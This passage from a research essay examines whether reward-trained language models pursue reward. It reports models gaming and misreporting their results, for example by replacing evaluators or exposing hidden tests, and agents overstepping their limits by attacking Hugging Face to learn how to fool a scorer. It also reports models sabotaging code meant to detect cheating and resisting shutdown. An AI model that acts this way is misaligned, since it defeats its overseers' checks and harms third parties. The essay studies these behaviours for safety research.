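The low rate doesn't prove indifference, because a second press soon after the first yields almost no reward. Still, an agent that was good at maximizing reward would press once and then solve the puzzle, collecting both rewards. *Satisfied, Not Solving* found that solving the task was optimal at every setting it checked. These agents neither did the task nor maximized their reward. Plausibly, the reset used up the internal reward that would otherwise have led them to the key and the door. One would expect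 this of the shaped robot, whose training reinforces whatever it happens to do, but not of the planner.

A similar problem can arise in language models that grade their own work. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) tested Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on three tasks. When their own grades determined their reward, the models gave themselves much higher grades without becoming correspondingly more accurate, especially at summarizing. When the grades no longer affected the reward, the inflation shrank, though the models could still be overconfident. When grades determined the reward, training directly reinforced giving high ones. The models didn't have to do the task worse to get that reward, because a model can write a good summary and still overrate it.

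### Training models to please or cheat a grader

In 2025 several teams deliberately trained language models to please or cheat whatever scored them. These experiments can show what a reward-seeking model would be like and how cheating spreads, but they are weaker evidence of what ordinary training produces.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on documents describing the supposed tastes of reward models, which are programs that score another model's answers. One of these invented tastes was for chocolate in recipes. They then trained the model to exploit some of the tastes, and found that it also exploited others it had only read about. A collection of fixed habits would not explain this, because the model had never practiced exploiting those other tastes. This is good evidence that the model pursued reward, in the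 sense of choosing whatever it believed a scorer would like. But the researchers gave it this hidden aim on purpose, to see whether teams of investigators could discover it.

In *School of Reward Hacks*, Mia Taylor and colleagues studied a milder kind of cheating by fine-tuning models on more than 1,000 answers that exploited a stated grading method. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, give the example of a thank-you note graded by counting phrases such as "grateful". The fine-tuned models also exploited new grading methods, tended to choose graders who knew less, and, when asked to write reward functions for themselves, wrote ones that gave them the maximum reward.

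Stuffing a note with thanks is specification gaming. Picking an ignorant grader or a generous reward function is closer to reward pursuit, since it improves the score before any work begins. But GPT-4.1, one of the models in the study, also wrote fantasies about ruling as a dictator and tried to avoid being shut down, which no grader had asked for. This suggests that the model had learned a persona, perhaps that of an untrustworthy AI that cheats, and that its preference for lenient graders was part of that persona. All of this behaviour came from imitating examples, so it would not count under Turner's test even if the preference for reward were stronger.

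In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat in coding environments from the company's real training, then trained it in those environments with reinforcement learning. As the model learned to cheat, other kinds of bad behaviour increased. It cooperated with malicious users and pretended to share its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of cases.

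The cheating was specification gaming, because the model made tests report success without doing the work properly. The wider misbehaviour looks more like a persona. Learning to cheat may have led the model to take on the character of an AI that cheats, including other bad behaviour associated with such an AI. MacDiarmid and colleagues found support for this when they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable. It still learned to cheat, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. This instruction would not obviously have weakened a desire for reward, because cheating earned the same reward either way.

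Khursheed and colleagues tested whether a better persona would protect a model from learning to cheat. They taught a constitution that included the rule "Never Game an Evaluation" to gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, then trained the model in coding environments that rewarded cheating. They measured the result on coding problems whose tests contradicted the instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating.

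Without the constitution, the reward for cheating raised the model's cheating rate on one set of these problems from 3% to 38%. The models with the constitution also learned to cheat, even when training continued to reward them for following it. But they cheated less than the original model on the short writing and question-answering tasks from *School of Reward Hacks*. Their cheating had carried over to new coding problems more than to other kinds of tasks. This fits a habit learned in coding better than a general desire for reward.

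### Why a model's stated reasons do not settle the question

Many recent models write out a chain of thought before they act, and it sometimes mentions reward. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI studied this in a stretch of training that improved the abilities of OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training. They use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the scenario, as a board-game player might think about the referee.

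Metagaming increased during this training. In alignment tests, the share of answers in which the model said it was in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this stage of training included no alignment tasks. The model also wrote more about reward and searched more often for a grader. In one scenario, it considered what to tell a safety board in order "to maximize final reward".

Turner points out that a sentence like this can have several meanings. "Reward" may be loose language for doing well. The model may be repeating how AIs talk about reward in its training text. It may want reward as a means to something else, or it may value reward for its own sake. Only the last would make reward its final goal. These meanings are hard to tell apart in the o3 transcripts, where the model used "reward", "grade" and "score" more or less interchangeably. Schoen and Nitishinskaya concluded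 that one can't read the model's reasons for misbehaving directly from its chain of thought.

A model's written justification may not be the reason for its decision. In another part of their study, Khursheed and colleagues rewarded models for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems. In 92% of their harmful answers, the models with a constitution argued that its rules didn't apply, compared with 34% for the model without one. All the models had learned to give harmful answers because doing so earned reward, but those with a constitution also seem to have had rules to explain away.

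The absence of such reasoning is also ambiguous. In a task that tempted the model to falsify records, metagaming fell from 54.9% of samples in the checkpoint saved near the end of this training to 2.7% in the released o3, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The released model may have learned either to be honest for good reasons or not to write down its thoughts about oversight. Schoen and Nitishinskaya said they could not yet tell which.

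*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a simpler experiment with much less narrative context. The model is told to give one kind of number, but a hint indicates that a different kind will earn the reward. The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than an early one or the released o3. It would even decode a hint written in an extremely obscure programming language to follow it. It sometimes followed the hint after being told that this would be misaligned and that people would review its reasoning, and it often decided that the threat was a bluff.

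Readers disagreed about the motive. One argued that only a model close to a pure reward-seeker would take such obvious bait, because a schemer would want to look trustworthy. The essay's author replied that the model often convinced itself that nobody would catch it, or that the developers really wanted it to follow the hint. A model trained only for ability would also have had little reason to expect bad consequences from looking misaligned. In the experiment, the model disregarded an instruction in order to get a reward it had inferred, but it only followed the hint and did not tamper with the mechanism that assigned the reward.

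### Changing what a model believes about its grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) changed what a model believed its grader wanted and checked whether the model's behaviour changed too, rather than relying on its stated reasons. A reward-seeker should adapt to the new belief, like the planner that switched from litter to chairs.

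Researchers fine-tuned two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that the grader preferred single quotation marks in code and users preferred double ones, while the other learned the reverse. The documents had to cover both preferences because a model trained only on the grader's might reasonably infer that users shared it. They never described how AIs behaved, so the model had no behaviour to imitate.

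Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models they had trained to please a grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. It usually identified whom each model had been trained to please, although the model trained to please users sided slightly with the grader on three of four evaluations. They then applied the method to models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests. On short Python tasks, they measured how often a model used one of two equivalent ways to build a list. Swapping the grader's preference shifted this rate by an average of 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the version trained to cheat. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose from 2 points to 15. The documents never mentioned the cheats the models had learned, so a narrow habit of cheating would not explain the increase.

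Either way of building a list completes the task, so a model can please the grader without doing the task any worse. In a harder experiment, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, but could finish its coding assignment only by using it. In one version, the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other, the documents swapped these preferences.

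| Stage of o3's training | Broke the promise when it believed the grader wanted the task finished | Broke the promise when it believed the grader wanted honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Believing that the grader wanted the task finished roughly doubled the early checkpoint's odds of breaking the promise and multiplied the late checkpoint's odds by about 68. A task about falsifying records showed a similar pattern. Across 14 coding evaluations, the model also sided increasingly with the grader on style as training went on, while its choices between users, leadership and the law changed comparatively little.

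The test behind the 9% figure comes close to offering the choice Turner asks for, because a model that keeps its promise can't finish the assignment. When the late checkpoint believed that the grader wanted honesty and leadership wanted the work done, it gave up the task about 91% of the time. Taken at face value, this means it chose approval without the task more than 70% of the time. But the model may have been inclined to keep promises anyway. The early checkpoint broke fewer promises after either set of documents than before, and Højmark and colleagues suspect that the documents made honesty more prominent. Keeping a promise also doesn't interfere with the reward signal.

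The experiment also covers only one training run of one model family, mostly on short coding tasks, and the fine-tuning could have had unmeasured side effects. It does not distinguish seeking approval as a final goal from seeking it as a means to another goal.

There is also a dispute about how far the finding extends. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* distinguishes "reward-instilled reflexes", which continue even when they no longer serve any purpose, from "flexible reward-pursuit", which adapts to whatever is rewarded now. In the discussion below the essay, a critic cited the contrastive experiment as evidence that models do adapt to what they think the grader wants. The author already accepted this but maintained that much of what users see in ordinary work is reflex. The two positions are compatible if models pursue approval mainly in situations that resemble their training.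 Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a particular range of situations, not something a model has or lacks overall.

### Whether any result meets Turner's test

None of these results meets all of Turner's conditions. Those that come closest fall short in different ways:

| Result | Takes reward without the task over 70% of the time | Comes from standard training | Influences the signal itself |
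|---|---|---|---|
| *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* | No, it tampered in under 0.2% of trials | Partly, since the tasks were built to reward gaming | Yes, in those few trials |
| Agents with a reset, in Metoyer | Unclear, since they failed the task but seldom pressed the button | Yes | Yes |
| *School of Reward Hacks* | Not tested in this form | No, it came from demonstrations | Partly, by writing generous reward functions |
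| Late o3 checkpoint, in Højmark and colleagues | Arguably, in one version of one task | Mostly, though fine-tuning supplied the beliefs | No |

The puzzle-solving agents changed their reward signal after ordinary training, but they worked in tiny grid worlds, which lack the diverse contexts that Turner requires. The o3 checkpoint is much more capable and closely tracked what its grader would reward, but the experiment gave it no control over its score. None of these studies gave a capable model, across many kinds of task, a working way to set its own reward that meant leaving the task undone. Turner's prediction has therefore survived so far, partly because few experiments could have refuted it.

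## Observed behaviour: what cheating by recent models shows

Models also cheat in tests that weren't designed to make them cheat. METR, an independent organisation that measures what AI models can do, repeatedly saw this while testing OpenAI's o3 on programming and AI research. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a task in which o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. Instead, o3 wrote code that looked up the correct answer, which the scoring system had already calculated, and switched off a step needed to time the program properly. In another task, o3 replaced the evaluator with a version that always reported a perfect score.

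This looks like reward tampering, but METR points out that the model receives no reward for its scores on these evaluations. Suppose a visitor counts the litter robot's wrappers but never presses the button. If the robot alters her count, it gets no press. It might wrongly expect one, or it might be doing what led to presses in the past. METR favours the second kind of explanation, in which o3 learned to cheat during training and also does so in evaluations that resemble training.

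METR detected cheating in 0.7% of an early o3 version's runs on a set of tasks called HCAST, and in every run on one task from another set, RE-Bench. It found these cases by reading runs that had suspiciously high scores or that another model had flagged, so it may have missed some. It wrote mainly about o3 because it had many examples from that model. These cases are therefore weak evidence of how often models cheat in ordinary work, but cheating does occur in work that resembles it. According to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*, the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, noticed cheating when agents attempted freelance projects, where an agent might, for instance, fake a 3D rendering with an image generator.

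### Four explanations and what they predict

A model that cheats may be pursuing the score itself, or success at the task as it understands the task. It may have no such aim and be following a habit that training reinforced. Or it may want the score as a means to something else, like the schemers in the behavioral selection model. These explanations make different predictions if someone removes the scorer or tells the model not to cheat:

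| What drives the model | It learns that nobody will score the work | Someone tells it that cheating is unwanted |
|---|---|---|
| The score itself | Has no reason to cheat, or to work | Stops only if it expects cheating to cost it the score |
| Success at the task, as it understands the task | Works as before | Stops, if it had misunderstood what people wanted |
| A habit from training | Cheats wherever the work resembles its training | Changes little, unless training also taught it to obey such instructions |
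| The score as a means to a further end | Does whatever now serves that end | Stops if cheating would now threaten that end |

METR tried the second change on one task. It ran o3 20 times with each of four instructions added to the prompt and counted how often the model's first response contained a plan to cheat. Telling o3 to solve the task as intended, or not to cheat, made almost no difference, and o3 still planned to cheat in most runs. When the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with real consequences, o3 planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs, although METR thought the model could probably tell that the scenario was contrived.

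METR also showed o3 its own plan for the graphics-chip task and asked whether it fitted the user's intention. o3 answered "no" 10 times out of 10, so it seems unlikely that a misunderstanding explains the cheating on that task. On some other tasks, o3 reliably said that its cheating was what the user wanted, so misunderstanding may explain some of the cheating overall.

These results don't show whether o3 was pursuing the score or acting from habit. The added instructions gave o3 no reason to think that cheating would lower its score, so a model pursuing the score could ignore them, as could one acting from habit. Its behaviour in a task about programming contests points towards habit. There, o3 often assumed that it had the answers somewhere and wrote code to read them, although there were none. METR counted this as cheating because training seemed a likely source of the behaviour. But a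 model pursuing a high score would have done the same if it wrongly assumed that it had the answers.

None of these reports describes a run in which METR removed the scorer. The closest comparison in them is between the two sets of tasks. On RE-Bench, where o3 could read the whole scoring function, it cheated more than 43 times as often as on HCAST, which implies a rate of about 30% on RE-Bench. Seeing the function makes cheating easier and may also bring it to mind, so all four explanations could account for the difference. The RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder, and METR ran them with different supporting software. The laboratory experiment that changed o3's beliefs about its grader is closer to the right test, and in it o3's behaviour followed the grader's supposed preferences.

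### The spread in GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon

By June 2026, cheating was common enough to make a measurement unreliable. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic software. In one task, the model used its intermediate submissions to expose hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

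METR was trying to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that a model completes half the time. The result depended on how METR scored the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
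| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

For example, a model might make 20 attempts at day-long tasks, succeeding honestly in 7, failing honestly in 5, and getting a passing score by cheating in 8. Its success rate is 35% if cheating counts as failure, 58% if the evaluator discards those attempts, and 75% if cheating counts as success. Its time horizon is below a day by the first figure and above a day by the other two.

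The gap becomes enormous because METR has few long tasks to constrain the estimate. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that only 5 of the 228 tasks in the suite take people 16 hours or more. For several of the most informative long tasks, every attempt METR had collected involved cheating, so discarding the cheating left no data. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work.

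METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. The highest does not show that Sol can do seven weeks of work without cheating, and the lowest may be too low, since a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Based on other benchmarks and the long-term trend, METR believed that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post, but METR said that it changed none of its conclusions as a result. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes capabilities as getting harder to measure.

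The 24-fold spread measures how much of the model's apparent success on long tasks came from cheating, but not why the model cheated. Exposing hidden tests would help a model whose goal is a high score, but training could also have reinforced the trick, or a model might consider it fair to find out about the tests. METR observed that Sol reasoned a good deal about the evaluation environment, which suggests that its cheating was more flexible than a reflex. The incidents OpenAI shared with METR included attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. A schemer might do this, but so might any model that expects a penalty. METR thought that prompts and task wording could affect how much a model cheats, but it published no comparison for Sol like the one for o3.

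### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must use a specified flaw to break into a practice program and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and reasoning. About 95% of the agents were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

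METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the attack seemed "primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer rather than stealing answer keys." The best evidence is that the agents already had the answers. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and within hours they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that a scorer would check the record of their actions and fail any agent that had obtained the flag improperly. They tried to find out how this scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version actually ran no such check, so submitting the calculated flag would have passed.

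The agents' written reasoning also supports this interpretation. METR had AI agents label the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour. The labelers tagged 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as wanting solutions or records of other attempts. When the labelers had to choose one main motive, they chose the scorer for about 60 agents and solutions or records for about 30.

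These numbers are less precise than they look. Most of the agents expressed both motives, and METR said the two were often hard to separate, because an agent could want records of other attempts to learn about the scorer. The labels came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the incident and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading. METR didn't have time to check them carefully. Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help and just hoped to find something useful. Still, the agents' actions fit the labels, since most of their activity before the attack went into ways of fooling the evaluation.

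Of the four explanations, pursuit of the score best fits what the agents did with the flag. An agent with a simple habit of grabbing the answer would have submitted it and passed. Instead, many agents held a false belief about the scorer, so they kept working and changed their plans to suit that belief. But METR did not look closely at what they eventually submitted.

OpenAI's technical report calls the behaviour a byproduct of the models "attempting to solve the cybersecurity evaluations". This is plausible only if "solve" means being marked as having solved the task, in which case the explanation is the same as pursuit of the score. The instructions told the agents to use the specified flaw and said that any other approach would fail. Agents often wrote that their actions were out of scope, and one continued because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part.

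The instruction was also a natural test of how models respond to being told that cheating is unwanted. It mostly led the agents to look for ways to hide how they had cheated. But the agents learned from it both what OpenAI wanted and what would lose them the score. An agent that cared only about the score would have responded to the second, as these agents did.

Habit probably played some part too. OpenAI said its agents had used unauthorised message boards during training since May, and one researcher told METR that training had taught agents to collaborate in certain cases. Agents often joined whatever work was under way without much deliberation. They also readily tried to alter the record of their actions but seemed to make little effort to alter their written reasoning, though a scorer could also have read that. OpenAI tries not to train on that reasoning, so METR suggests the agents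 may have learned to ignore the possibility that scorers would read it.

Some agents put other agents' scores ahead of their own. One agent agreed to end its run early, with a very large budget left, so that the others could learn about the scorer. It had already seen the flag, so it expected to fail and reasoned that its own utility might be "already near zero". Another agent dropped a risky experiment minutes before submitting because the experiment might have kept it from passing. Neither case suggests a hidden long-term plan. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, relaying press reports from October, describes the attack on Hugging Face as an attempt to hide the agents' cheating. METR found that the agents often reasoned about evading automated checks but rarely about evading people, though it warned that its AI-run searches could have missed stronger cases.

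A better test would be to rerun the tasks after convincing the agents that nothing would read the record of their actions. An agent pursuing the score should then submit the flag and stop. METR couldn't try this on the internal model because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident.

Financiarul also reports an analysis of the grading by Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors. An agent that admitted defeat got the same failing score as one caught cheating. If a pass scores 1 and both kinds of failure score 0, an agent with an impossible task and any chance $p$ of cheating successfully does better by cheating than by admitting defeat. If getting caught scored −1 instead, the expected score from cheating would be $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$, so cheating would be better only when $p$ was above a half. Knox thought the missing penalty was probably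 one of the causes. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) likewise lists "difficult tasks without a safe exit" among the factors that help explain the incident. Such grading gives an agent that seeks a high score a reason to cheat, but if developers graded training the same way, it would also reinforce the habit of cheating.

We can't tell from the incident how common this behaviour is. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 700 attackers were at most a few per cent of them. Yet when the attack began, 533 agents had been on the message board for at least four hours, and more than 90% of them joined. The agents that didn't join may have behaved better, or may have had solvable tasks and never found the board.

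### Different models, unknown training

Later measurements show that leading models differ greatly. In October 2026 the Center for AI Safety's CheatBench put the chance of cheating at 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, 39% for Muse Spark 1.3, 75% for Gemini and 78% for Grok. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives figures from a tracker run by the security company Gray Swan, ranging from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Opus 5.5 scored 4.1% there, so the rate also depends on the test.

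Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes be effective in managing cheating. This differs from METR's experience with o3 in 2025. Newer models may take such instructions as a correction, or they may have learned that graders who give them also penalize cheating.

The range of rates makes it unlikely that training with reward always produces the same amount of cheating. But a low rate is also ambiguous. METR warned in 2025 that if developers penalize the cheating they detect, models may learn to cheat in ways that are harder to spot. After testing Sol, METR said the model's open misbehaviour was reassuring in one respect, because it suggested OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, since those models could have learned to avoid detection.

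Investigators can't tell which of these has happened without knowing what each model's training rewarded, and developers keep most of this private. OpenAI redacted some details of how it trained the internal model in the Hugging Face incident, and METR's investigation did not cover how training caused the behaviour. Shortly before that investigation began, METR had called for independent investigators to trace misbehaviour to the particular training runs that reinforced it. The Decoder reports that METR acknowledges a full investigation of this kind could take weeks or months.
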